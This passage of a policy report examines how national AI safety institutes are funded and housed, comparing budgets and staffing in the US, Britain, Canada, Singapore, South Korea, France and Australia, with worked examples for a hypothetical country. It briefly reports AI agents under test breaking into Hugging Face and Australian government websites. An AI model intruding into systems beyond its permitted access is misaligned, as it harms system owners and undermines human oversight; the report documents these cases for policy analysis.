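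The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The summary in its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and elsewhere in general terms but gives no figure for CAISI.

The government is running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds it when Congress has not passed the regular spending bills. The resolution expires on 11 December 2026 and largely holds spending at the previous year's level, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). At a rate of $10 million a year, CAISI's share for the 72 days the resolution covers would be about $2 million, which is hardly enough to fill 34 new posts.

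The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that funding levels were still under negotiation on 19 November. If the talks fail, Congress can extend the stopgap or let parts of the government shut down. An extension would keep CAISI open but probably postpone its growth again. The foundation, which campaigns for research funding, also described growing concern in Congress that agencies were delaying, redirecting or failing to spend money that Congress had already approved.

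### Why an authorisation is not money

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill by the California Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law. It authorises $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte considered this "insufficient" for the work the bill assigned and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. The committee chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the question to endanger the bill.

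Even a $100 million authorization would only have permitted the funding, because a separate appropriations committee decides how much an agency gets. By November 2026, four different yearly funding figures for CAISI were in circulation, and only one was an amount it could spend.

| Yearly figure | Where it comes from | Whether CAISI can spend it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Yes, and the stopgap largely continues it |
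| $20 million | Authorisation in H.R. 9363 | No, even if the bill becomes law |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 | Only if Congress appropriates it |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | No |

CAISI's funding depends on what Congress appropriates, whether or not H.R. 9363 passes. The bill would authorize $20 million, but CAISI would receive only $10 million if appropriators repeated last year's figure. If they accepted the president's request, it would receive $27 million even if the bill failed. CAISI has already run for three fiscal years on appropriations alone, without a law of its own.

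An authorisation is still worth having. It would set out CAISI's tasks, and a future government that wanted to abolish CAISI would have to change the law. It would also give supporters a figure to quote when appropriators offer less. But that figure, $20 million, is less than the president has already requested, so others could cite it to argue for restraint.

Writing an institute into law can also increase its workload faster than its income. According to a list of amendments from the House Science Committee, members agreed by voice vote to add standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their answers, and assessments of how far AI can do AI research on its own. They left the $20 million unchanged. A committee can easily add tasks when it does not have to find the money for them. A smaller country could avoid this problem if its law required a cost estimate for each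 new duty.

### What a named line can protect

Another NIST programme, the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, has stronger protection. It is a national network of centres that help small manufacturers improve their production. The programme has a basis in law and its own line in the text of the appropriation bill. For fiscal 2027 the administration proposed to end the programme, remove 89 posts and require the centres to support themselves, but the House bill keeps the programme's full $175 million.

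CAISI has neither protection. If NIST's management had to find savings, it could cut CAISI's share and still meet the $55 million minimum for AI research. A line in the act itself reading "not less than $10 million for CAISI" would protect that amount at no extra cost to the Treasury.

Local support, rather than its budget line, may have saved the manufacturing programme. Its centres presumably have supporters in many congressional districts, and they may be why the programme has the line. An AI safety institute has one or two offices and no comparable local following. Its supporters are more likely to be researchers, campaigners and companies.

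In April 2026, one such coalition asked House appropriators to maintain and increase funding for NIST and CAISI. Its letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), had 26 signatories, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday. No frontier developer signed it, although OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had signed a similar appeal in 2024. The House bill that followed a month later did not name CAISI in its paragraphs on NIST.

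Britain's institute has a named line in DSIT's plan, but the line is guidance that the department can revise. Because it records what ministers intended, outsiders can at least see a later cut. They may not notice one if an institute's money is part of a general allocation for digital policy.

### New governments and new names

Both institutes have outlived the governments that founded them. CAISI began under Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. H.R. 9363 would rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its appropriation was $10 million both before and after the change of president.

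The funding survived partly because the description of the work changed. The fiscal 2026 agreement directed NIST to compare American and Chinese AI capabilities. The 2027 request includes $5 million for research and published evaluations that promote AI "that protects free speech and American values". Britain, by contrast, dropped speech from its institute's remit in 2025, but it too moved the emphasis from safety to security. Campaigners adopted the new vocabulary in their letter of April 2026, writing about innovation, competitiveness and American leadership and using the word "safety" only in the name of a signatory.

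Renaming an institute does little harm, but changing its mandate can waste several years of work, because studying bias and studying cyberattacks require different specialists. An institute in a small country could reduce this risk by building its core around tasks that any government is likely to want, such as testing the systems that hospitals and ministries use, and treating more contested subjects as separate projects. Research on those subjects would still be less secure than the institute itself.

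Support for the American institute now crosses party lines. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have backed Obernolte's $100 million. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same committee in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Yet the appropriation bill cleared its committee by only 32 votes to 28, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill also funds the Justice Department and the space agency, so members who agree about CAISI must settle their disputes over the rest of the bill before CAISI gets its money.

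Cross-party support may not be enough by itself. It has kept CAISI open and helped it get through committee, but three years of broad approval produced no increase in funding.

### Whether money follows incidents

Britain's increase followed several alarming incidents involving AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. In September, it emerged that an OpenAI model had breached an Australian government website. On 22 October, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The British government announced the £120 million two days later.

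The PHP flaws cannot explain much of the funding, since a sum of that size normally takes weeks to agree and the Budget was due anyway. The earlier incidents may well have helped secure it. A year before, when there were fewer such incidents to cite, the same institute received a flat budget to maintain its operations.

The American record fits the idea less well. The president requested the increase to $27 million in April and Obernolte offered his amendment in June, both before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. At a hearing the next day, Obernolte cited the attack as evidence that CAISI's work was urgent and again suggested about $100 million a year. By 19 November, Congress had not approved any of this money. Incidents gave supporters a better argument, but the funding still depended on a budget process that had stalled for other reasons.

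One increase in Britain is too little evidence for a rule. But if large sums do tend to follow scares, an institute will receive money when companies and other governments are also looking for the same specialists, and it may lose that money once the alarm fades. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for better computer systems in American agencies, gained and then lost money in this way. It received $25 million a year from 2019 to 2021 and then $1 billion from the pandemic relief act of 2021, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). Congress took back $100 million in fiscal 2024, and the yearly sum was down to $5 million by fiscal 2026, although the fund had its own law throughout.

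Suppose Norland's government responds to a hack by giving its institute an extra 12 million crowns. Each new specialist costs 0.2 million a year, and recruiting and vetting take nine months. If the institute must spend the money within two years, it can afford 30 specialists, who start after nine months and work for fifteen months each. That gives 37.5 years of specialist work and leaves 4.5 million unspent on salaries. If it has six years, it can hire ten specialists, who work for just over five years each and provide 52.5 years of work in total. The longer period yields 40 per cent more work for the same grant, mainly because the institute loses nine months to recruitment once in six years rather than once in two.

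The calculation makes the short grant look better than it is, because it assumes that all 30 people stay until the last day. Some would start looking for other jobs well before the grant ended. Others would turn down the offer, because a fifteen-month contract at government pay is less attractive than a permanent post at an AI company.

Kratsios told the committee that CAISI should recruit talented people for short "tours of duty", since experts in testing can easily earn more in the private sector. This could work for an institute with enough permanent staff to train each new arrival and retain what the last one learned. But a small institute may have only one biologist, and it would lose its ability to judge biological risks when that person left.

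### The case for short funding

There are good reasons to fund an institute for a short, fixed term. AI changes quickly, and a body designed for the models of 2024 may be doing the wrong tests by 2030. Another agency may do the work better. Public bodies seldom propose their own closure, so an end date forces ministers to decide whether the work is still worth the money. The manufacturing partnership also shows that an administration may be unable to end a long-lasting programme it considers unnecessary.

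A long funding settlement can also lock in the wrong amount. DSIT's plan would have held Britain's institute at £60 million until 2030, but it was out of date within a year. H.R. 9363 sets funding at $20 million a year until 2032, although its sponsor thinks the need is five times greater. Annual budgets allow Congress to correct the figure every year, but in three years it has not done so. Appropriators have tended to repeat the old number, which suggests that yearly funding is less flexible in practice than in theory.

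Short-term funding is a poor test of an institute's quality because its expiry threatens a good institute as much as a bad one. The best staff are likely to leave first, since they have the most offers, so the institute may be weaker by the time ministers decide to renew it. An institute that faces a renewal decision soon also has reason to avoid findings that would embarrass the minister who will make it. Success in AI safety is hard to see, because nothing visible happens when a test leads a company to fix a flaw, and a government under pressure to save money could easily conclude that the institute is doing little.

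Governments can review an institute without putting its whole budget at risk. They could fund its core work for four or five years, adjusting for inflation, and pay for projects on shorter terms. In the third year, outside reviewers could check whether developers changed anything after the institute's tests, whether ministries used its advice, and whether another body could do the work for less. Ministers would then announce their decision at least a year before the money ran out, so that a successful institute had time to keep its staff and a failing one to hand over its work. Australia's four-year grant and Canada's five-year one are long enough for this, provided ministers don't leave the decision to the last budget before the grants end.

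## Placing the institute in an existing research body

A small country can avoid some of the fixed costs of an AI safety institute by putting it inside an organisation that already has a building, a payroll and technical staff. In this hosted model, the government pays a university, public laboratory or research council to run the institute or its research programme. The host employs the staff, and a funding agreement sets out what they must do.

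Britain's institute, by contrast, is an office of the government, so ministers can direct its staff themselves. A grant programme without an institute gives ministers much less control, because it pays researchers for projects they proposed, and none of them has a duty to test a new model when it appears. Governments can also combine these arrangements, as Canada has done.

### Canada's divided institute

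The Canadian government promised C$50 million for AI safety in April 2024, alongside C$2 billion for computing, according to CIFAR's *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* (2024). That November, the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) described the sum as an initial five-year budget. Three bodies share the work. An office in the industry ministry oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. The National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, runs projects that ministers want, on subjects such as cybersecurity. CIFAR, a charity that brings together researchers from many universities, funds projects that the researchers propose.

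Davidson (2026) reported in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that CIFAR's share is C$27 million. If all of that comes out of the original C$50 million, the ministry's office and the National Research Council have C$23 million between them, or C$4.6 million a year.

In 2025 CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects, including a system to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns, safeguards for vulnerable users of companion chatbots, and a study of the reliability of 11 leading models. According to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025), ten of the year's awards were one-year grants of C$100,000, each supporting up to two postdoctoral researchers. A project that hires two can spend at most C$50,000 on each, which would leave nothing for equipment. Grants of this size can bring young researchers into the field,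 but they can't support a permanent testing team.

The programme also started slowly. C$27 million spread evenly over five years would be C$5.4 million a year, more than twice what CIFAR awarded in 2025. Some of the difference presumably covers CIFAR's own costs, and new programmes usually take time to find good projects. Awards have continued in 2026, including about C$1 million for four Canadian projects in the British-led Alignment Project.

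The 2024 announcement gave no final year for the five years of funding. The money runs out in March 2029 if the period began with the 2024/25 financial year, or in November 2029 if it began with the launch.

In June 2026, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* committed another C$50 million to expand the institute's work on emerging risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". The commitment has no stated period. Spread over five years, it would add C$10 million a year. If it has to be spent by March 2029, when the original funding ends, it would add about C$18 million a year.

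The November 2026 budget seems to have added no money for the institute. The new AI measures listed in BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026) include C$6.2 million for Canada's part in an international AI partnership, but nothing for the institute. On 3 December, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced C$2 million for the institute to study cyber defence, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The government had disclosed an AI-enabled attack on its own systems a few days earlier. It is unclear whether the C$2 million is new or part of June's C$50 million.

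In September 2026 Canada committed C$150 million, and Germany €100 million, to LawZero, a private non-profit laboratory in Montréal, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). Canada's share alone is three times the institute's founding budget. LawZero is building an AI system to monitor other AI systems, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that it chose its non-profit form to insulate itself from market and government pressure. That independence may well be good for its research, but it also means that ministers probably can't instruct LawZero to test a particular model or investigate a breach, so the investment does not replace an institute.

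### Singapore's university centre

Singapore made an existing university centre its AI safety institute. In July 2021 the government promised S$50 million over five years for research on digital trust, as The Edge Singapore reported. In June 2022 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that promotes and regulates the digital sector, appointed Nanyang Technological University to set up the Digital Trust Centre. The money comes from IMDA and the National Research Foundation. According to the centre's *About Us*, the grant started on 1 October 2022.

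The usual figure of S$10 million a year comes from dividing the grant by five, and it overstates what the institute receives from the grant. When the centre opened, its subjects included secure data sharing and digital identity as well as the trustworthiness of algorithms, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. The centre later took on the role of safety institute, and the same grant has to cover all of this work. IMDA may also contribute staff or money, which would make the institute's budget larger than its share of the grant.

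The centre's five years of funding began in October 2022 and end in September 2027, less than a year away. No renewal is publicly known. A likely source is the more than S$1 billion that Singapore plans to spend on public AI research through 2030. The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) lists responsible AI among the priorities. The centre will have to compete with other research for that money, but the programme it would apply to already exists.

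### South Korea's institute inside ETRI

South Korea placed its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large public laboratory. The institute has research divisions for policy, evaluation and technology. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, the plan was to open in 2024 with ten ETRI employees and some people on loan from elsewhere, then hire about 20 more.

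South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened with eight staff. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported a target of 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. The newspaper also described a shortage of people for international work and linked it to the institute's position as an affiliate of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). The evidence for that link is weak, since a new office inside a ministry would probably have been short of people in its first weeks too. The institute's budget is unconfirmed, so its staffing is the best guide to its size.

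ETRI contributes technical experience as well as people. Its researchers spent more than five years developing an international standard for testing AI systems, and the institute can draw on that work without paying for it again.

The Korean institute also has a legal basis that Britain's lacks. Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute, according to the OECD. The law gives the institute some protection against closure, but it probably lets ETRI decide how to divide its staff between the institute and its other laboratories.

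### France and India

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), announced in January 2025, has no single host. It brings together four existing bodies: the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, a government unit that analyses digital platforms, and the testing laboratory LNE. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the prime minister, leads the institute.

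The four bodies brought staff and equipment from the start. LNE (2025) reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in fields such as language processing and robotics. Much of that work predates today's frontier models and measured accuracy, so it gives LNE experience in designing fair tests but not necessarily in testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

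France's arrangement also makes the cost hard to see. INESIA has no confirmed budget, and each member presumably pays its own staff. The French Senate reported 18 new posts for the secretariat in the 2026 budget, while other bodies in the same budget programme lost 25. Some of the new posts may be for AI, but the secretariat has many other duties. This lack of visibility makes the spending hard for opponents to attack, but just as hard for supporters to defend when a member needs its experts back.

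In January 2025 India announced a hub-and-spoke institute, in which a central office sets the agenda and universities and other research bodies do the work. This model appears closer to CIFAR's programme than to the French institute, because the partners take on particular projects rather than lending their permanent staff.

| Country | Who does the work | Founding money | Later money, to December 2026 |
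|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | CIFAR's grant holders and the National Research Council, with an office in the ministry | C$50 million over five years | C$50 million with no stated period, and C$2 million for cyber research |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million over five years for the whole centre | None known |
| South Korea | ETRI | No confirmed sum; about 30 staff planned | None known |
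| France | Four public bodies, led by the defence and security secretariat | No confirmed sum | 18 posts for the secretariat, not all for AI |

### How a host saves money

A new institute needs offices, a payroll, computer support, lawyers and someone to run its purchasing. A university already has all of these and can serve 20 more people for much less than the institute would spend setting them up itself. The university normally recovers its cost through overhead, a percentage added to the institute's direct spending.

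Norland's hypothetical institute has fixed costs of 6 million crowns a year, including 2 million for offices and administration, and spends another half a million on each model it tests. If it moves to a university, it stops paying the 2 million and instead pays the university 20 per cent of its remaining costs.

| Models tested per year | Cost on its own | Cost inside a university |
|---|---|---|
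| 2 | 7 million | 6 million |
| 6 | 9 million | 8.4 million |
| 12 | 12 million | 12 million |
| 16 | 14 million | 14.4 million |

An institute that runs two tests a year saves a seventh of its budget by moving into a university. At twelve tests a year the saving disappears, because the university charges its percentage on every test, even though extra tests don't require more lawyers or payroll clerks. A percentage fee therefore suits a small institute, but one that expects to grow should negotiate a fixed fee or a cap.

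The larger benefit may be saving time. Singapore's centre was already running when the government made it the safety institute, and the Korean institute could open with people who already worked for ETRI, so neither had to wait for a first round of recruitment. A host outside the ministry may also escape limits on government hiring. Canada wants to cut its federal workforce by 28,000 jobs by 2029, according to Biometric Update's *Canada announces $1B in funding for digital overhaul of public services*, which will make it harder for a ministry to create posts for AI specialists. Universities also often have more freedom over pay, although they still can't match what a frontier developer offers.

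Computing is cheaper to share for a similar reason. Testing needs a lot of computing power for a few weeks and then very little until the next model arrives, so an institute that bought its own machines would leave them idle for much of the year. A university can let other researchers use the machines between tests. The institute does need a right to priority when a model arrives, or it will have to wait for those researchers to finish.

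A host can also limit the harm from a sudden loss of funding. If Norland's grant ended, a stand-alone institute would have to dismiss its specialists, whereas a university might move them to other projects until new money arrived. The testing would still stop, but the country would keep their expertise.

### What the government gives up

Secure access is probably the most serious loss. Universities have many visitors and reward staff for publishing, while an institute may hold an unreleased model or a recipe for a pathogen. A host can build a locked room with a separate network and require security vetting, but these measures add costs that hosting was supposed to avoid. Vetting also takes months and may exclude some of the foreign researchers who made the university attractive.

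Canada and France both kept a government body in charge of sensitive matters. The British and Canadian governments renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They promised to share sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels" and to explore joint evaluations. A university researcher without clearance presumably couldn't read such a report, but Canada can receive it because it has officials as well as grant holders. Having a security secretariat in the lead serves the same purpose in France.

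Placing the institute in a research body can also slow its response to emergencies. When an AI agent breaks into a government system, a minister can order civil servants to drop their other work, but a host's staff have obligations under a funding agreement, and the researcher who knows most about the model may be halfway through another project. Paying for projects can be slow too. Canada's government announced C$2 million for cyber research within days of disclosing an attack, but studies of how to detect such attacks will probably take months or years to produce anything the affected departments can use.

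A funding agreement can deal with part of this in advance. Norland could pay its host to keep two specialists on call, at 0.2 million crowns each, and reserve the right to redirect a fifth of the other staff in an emergency. This would cost 0.4 million a year, slightly less than one model test. Without such terms, the government would have to negotiate them during an emergency.

Ministers also lose some control over what researchers study. According to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, CIFAR's programme directors chose to focus first on known and emerging risks and set aside the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. The programme's published aims do cover the loss of human control over AI systems, so this may be mostly a difference in emphasis. Canadian ministers who want a particular question answered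 can give it to the National Research Council instead, which is a good reason to fund both researcher-led and government-directed work.

Distance from ministers also has advantages. University staff have less reason to soften findings that would embarrass the government, and a new minister can't rename or redirect the institute by administrative order. This protection lasts only as long as the funding agreement. The host also has its own interests, and may prefer research that could win prizes to routine testing of chatbot updates.

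### Research grants as income

Unlike a ministry office, an institute inside a university can usually apply for competitive research grants. For these grants, a public funder or foundation invites proposals, outside experts score them, and the funder pays for the best. Many funders accept applications only from universities and recognised research organisations, so an institute may be eligible only because of its host.

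The awards fund a stated piece of work and typically last one to five years. Canada's ten small grants ran for one year. The Canadian projects in the Alignment Project receive up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

A grant may not cover the full cost of the work, so winning one can reduce the amount of testing an institute does. Suppose that every million crowns of direct spending on a project adds 250,000 in rent, administration and management, but the funder adds only 10 per cent for overhead. The institute is then 150,000 crowns short for each million. If its projects have direct costs of 5 million a year, it must find 750,000 a year from its core funding, which would otherwise have paid for one and a half model tests.

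Grants work well for research because a scientist can describe a question in advance and say roughly how long it will take to answer. They don't suit a duty to test new models, because nobody writing a proposal in January knows which models will come out in September, and the funding decision may take longer than the gap between two releases. Reviewers also tend to reward new ideas, whereas a regular test has to be run the same way each time to be useful. An institute could reasonably seek a grant to invent a better test for cyberattack skills, but it should use its core budget to run that test.

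Relying on grants also makes income unstable, even for an institute that usually wins them. Suppose Norland's institute has grown and now receives 15 million crowns a year. Core funding provides 9 million, and three grants of 2 million a year each provide the other 6 million, or 40 per cent. Each grant lasts three years, and one ends each year. If the institute renews none of them, its income falls to 13 million in the second year, 11 million in the third and 9 million in the fourth.

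Renewing most of them helps less than one might expect. The table assumes that the result of one application does not affect the next.

| Chance of renewing each grant | Chance of renewing all three | Average income in year four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 12 million |
| 80% | 51% | 13.8 million |
| 90% | 73% | 14.4 million |

An institute that wins four out of five renewals has only an even chance of going three years without losing a grant. At 0.2 million crowns per specialist, up to ten jobs depend on each renewal. Replacing anyone who leaves early takes another nine months.

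A reserve would reduce the damage. One million crowns would keep ten specialists employed for six months while the institute applied for other funding. Universities can often carry such a reserve over between years, whereas a ministry may have to return unspent money to the treasury.

Whether 40 per cent of income is too much to take from grants depends on the size of the institute. With core funding of 9 million, Norland could lose all three grants, pay its fixed costs of 6 million and still test six models a year. If its total income were 9 million, with the same 40 per cent from grants, core funding would be only 5.4 million, and losing the grants would leave it unable to pay its fixed costs.

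## Whether the budget fits the mandate

A budget is adequate if it lets an institute carry out its mandate to a stated standard, such as reporting on every new frontier model within six weeks of its release. Parity, by contrast, means spending as much as another country, either in total or relative to the country's size. An institute with a narrow mandate may need only a tenth of Britain's budget, and one that matches Britain's spending can still run short if ministers give it more to do.

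Australia's government set a budget for its AI safety institute in late 2025 and proposed a demanding new duty for it less than a year later.

### Australia's A$29.8 million

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *2025-2026 Additional Estimates*, a list of budget measures, allocates the institute A$29.8 million over four years from 2025/26 and then A$7.9 million a year from 2029/30. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* puts the four-year total at A$29.9 million, including A$3.5 million for the first year. The difference is probably due to rounding. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* gives the correct figure for 2029/30 but reports the four-year total as a yearly sum, which overstates the institute's annual funding fourfold.

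With either total, about A$8.8 million a year is left for the three years to June 2029. The Australian institute's budget then falls by 10 per cent, to A$7.9 million a year, with no end date, although a later government could still cut it. Singapore's centre has no promise of funding after its grant ends in September 2027.

Inflation could make the drop in 2029 considerably larger. If costs rise by 3 per cent a year and the government does not adjust the funding to match, A$7.9 million in 2029/30 would buy what A$7.2 million bought three years earlier. The institute's budget would then buy 18 per cent less than in 2026/27.

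Other AI programmes received much more than the institute. The budget update that funded it also put A$225 million into the government's own use of AI. In May 2026 the government offered up to A$70 million in "AI Accelerator" grants to encourage AI development, according to Information Age's *Federal budget 2026* (2026). These sums suggest that Australia could have afforded more testing, though they don't show how much testing should cost.

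### Pocock's question and Ayres's answer

In the first half of 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked why the institute's budget was so modest compared with those of the British and Canadian institutes. He was speaking at Senate estimates, the hearings where senators question ministers about spending. Dudley-Nicholson put the British institute's budget at about A$120 million a year and the Canadian one's at C$50 million over five years.

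The British institute's budget of A$120 million is almost 14 times the Australian institute's A$8.8 million from 2026/27. Canada's institute gets C$10 million a year, or about A$11 million, so Australia's budget is only about a fifth smaller than Canada's.

Pocock had asked about money, and Tim Ayres, the industry minister, replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and would get stronger over time. He added that Australia was setting it up much like the British and Canadian institutes, inside the relevant department, but that comparison is about organisation, not funding.

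Pocock argued about parity and Ayres about adequacy, but neither gave a standard for judging the budget. At the launch in November 2025, Ayres had promised that the institute would have "all the capabilities that it needs" and called its task "a very big job". The website of Australia's AI Safety Institute lists three goals and many tasks under them, but not how many models the institute will test in a year, how thoroughly it will test them, or how soon it will report. Without such targets, ministers and critics can disagree about whether almost any budget is sufficient.

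### Comparing countries

The table below compares five institutes. It uses founding budgets for Canada and Singapore, and leaves out later funding with no stated period, including Britain's extra £120 million and Canada's second C$50 million. The ratios use rounded national incomes and populations (28 million for Australia, 41 million for Canada, 6.1 million for Singapore, 69 million for Britain and 340 million for the US).

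| Country | Total | Per year | Per head | Per million of GDP | Staff | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | A$7.5 million | A$0.27 | A$3 | About 25 affordable, as estimated below | Testing, monitoring, advice to regulators |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | C$10 million | A$0.27 | C$3 | No confirmed figure | Research through grants and government projects |
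| Singapore | S$50 million over five years, for the whole centre | S$10 million | A$1.90 | S$13 | No confirmed figure | Research on digital trust, testing tools |
| Britain | £240 million over four years | £66 million in 2025/26 | A$1.80 | £22 | About 100 | Testing before release, research, security advice |
| United States | Yearly appropriation | US$10 million | A$0.04 | US$0.30 | 34 more AI posts requested | Testing, measurement, comparison with Chinese models |

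The cost of testing a model doesn't depend on a country's population, so spending per person is a less useful measure for AI safety institutes than for schools or hospitals, where twice as many people need about twice as many teachers and nurses. Singapore and Britain spend nearly the same amount per person, but Britain's budget is more than ten times as large, so the two institutes can't be expected to do the same work.

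Suppose Norland has 5 million people, a neighbour has 50 million, and they have identical institutes, each with fixed costs of 6 million crowns. Those costs come to 1.20 crowns per person in Norland and 0.12 in the neighbour. The two institutes can do the same work, although spending per person makes Norland look ten times as generous.

The ratios can also lead to absurd targets. Kenya has about 57 million people, so matching Britain's spending per head would cost it more than A$100 million a year, which it could not afford. Matching Britain's spending as a share of national income would cost only about A$4 million, because Kenya's economy is small, and that might not cover an institute's fixed costs. A share of national income is still a reasonable guide to what a country can afford, though not to what the work costs.

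### The Medicare breach and the new duty

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can take actions by itself, broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the federal authorities until September, according to AAP's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor.

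The government commissioned a rapid review from its own agencies. On 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator. One recommendation would require AI companies to report cyber incidents. Another, Information Age reported, would create a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company could be guilty if its model caused harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

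Australia's planned AI safety regulator would enforce standards on every frontier developer that wants to operate in the country, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). It could penalise companies that break safety rules, fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. The AI Safety Institute would carry out those checks.

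This changes the institute's job. Ayres had told the Senate that the institute would advise and not regulate. It would still issue no penalties, but its findings could lead to them. A company that faces a large fine will look for mistakes in the test, so the institute will have to record every step, repeat the important results and perhaps defend them in court. A regulator needs firmer evidence to act on a finding than an adviser needs to tell a minister that a model can "probably" help a hacker, and producing that evidence takes more staff time.

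At present the institute can decide that a new model isn't worth assessing. If the law requires an independent check of every frontier model, the institute will also lose that choice, and the number of tests it must run will depend on how often developers release new models.

As of early December 2026, the government had not publicly announced any funding for the new task. Its mid-year budget update was due that month, and the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had warned against expecting "a whole bunch of new spending measures". He expected A$14 billion less revenue over four years and planned a modest net saving, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to see reduced government revenue as economy slows*. That makes an increase less likely but does not rule it out, since a few million dollars would hardly affect the total. The government could also wait until the May 2027 budget to pay for the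 assessments without leaving the institute short, because the regulator's powers depend on new laws.

### What A$8.8 million a year can buy

The institute's budget is A$8.8 million a year. If 30 per cent of it goes on computing and grants to outside researchers, A$6.2 million remains for staff. If each post costs A$250,000 a year, including offices and other overheads, that pays for about 25 people. South Korea plans an institute of about 30, so this rough estimate is at least plausible.

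The 30 per cent and the A$250,000 are assumptions, but advertised salaries provide a check on the second. The institute's first job advertisements, in January 2026, offered A$122,000 to A$173,000 for research scientists and engineers, and A$180,000 to A$200,000 for the head of research and testing. The table uses the midpoint of each range and an assumed A$300,000 for the general manager, whose pay is negotiable.

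| Post | Number | Salary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General manager | 1 | A$300,000 | A$300,000 |
| Head of research and testing | 1 | A$190,000 | A$190,000 |
| Research scientists and engineers | 12 | A$147,500 | A$1,770,000 |
| Risk specialists | 6 | A$126,000 | A$756,000 |
| Junior risk specialists | 5 | A$103,000 | A$515,000 |
| All staff | 25 | A$141,000 on average | A$3,531,000 |

At A$250,000 per post, the institute would have A$109,000 per person for everything except salary, such as pension contributions, offices, equipment, travel and security vetting. These overheads would equal 77 per cent of the average salary. If they were only 40 per cent, the same money would pay for 31 people, and at 100 per cent it would pay for 22. The estimate of 25 therefore seems reasonable, give or take several posts.

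The 30 per cent for computing and grants is harder to defend. The Indian Express put the British institute's staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, and Mint reported an annual budget of about £66 million. That is about £660,000 per employee, or A$1.3 million. At that rate, Australia's A$8.8 million would support only seven people. Much of the British money goes to computing, grants and other costs that a smaller institute could avoid. But if Australia wants to run demanding tests itself, it may need to spend half its budget on things other than staff, which would leave enough for about 17 people.

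The drop in funding in 2029 would also reduce the number of staff. If 30 per cent still went to computing and grants, A$7.9 million would pay for 22 people at A$250,000 each. If the cost of a post had risen by 3 per cent a year by then, it would pay for only 20.

### What 25 people can and cannot cover

The institute's published tasks include testing models and applications, tracking new capabilities, monitoring harms across the economy and advising regulators. It also does research, works with foreign institutes and deals with frontier developers under memorandums of understanding. A director with 25 people might divide them among these tasks as follows.

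| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Leadership, contracts and security | 4 |
| Testing models and applications | 6 |
| Research on AI behaviour and test methods | 3 |
| Tracking new capabilities | 3 |
| Monitoring harms in Australia | 2 |
| Advice to regulators and agencies | 5 |
| Foreign institutes and developers | 2 |

With five advisers, the institute could assign one to each area of law named on its website: privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and anti-discrimination. Three people could read what Britain and others publish about new models and explain it to ministers. Six testers could run existing tests, many of which are free, and take part in joint exercises with other countries. Australia has already contributed to exercises that tested how models perform in different languages and whether agents leak data or help with fraud.

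A team of six would be too small to develop its own tests for every serious danger. It might include two specialists in cyberattacks, one in biology, one in how to get past a model's safeguards, and two engineers. The biologist could test whether a model helps with making a pathogen or spend several months writing a better test, but could not do both at once.

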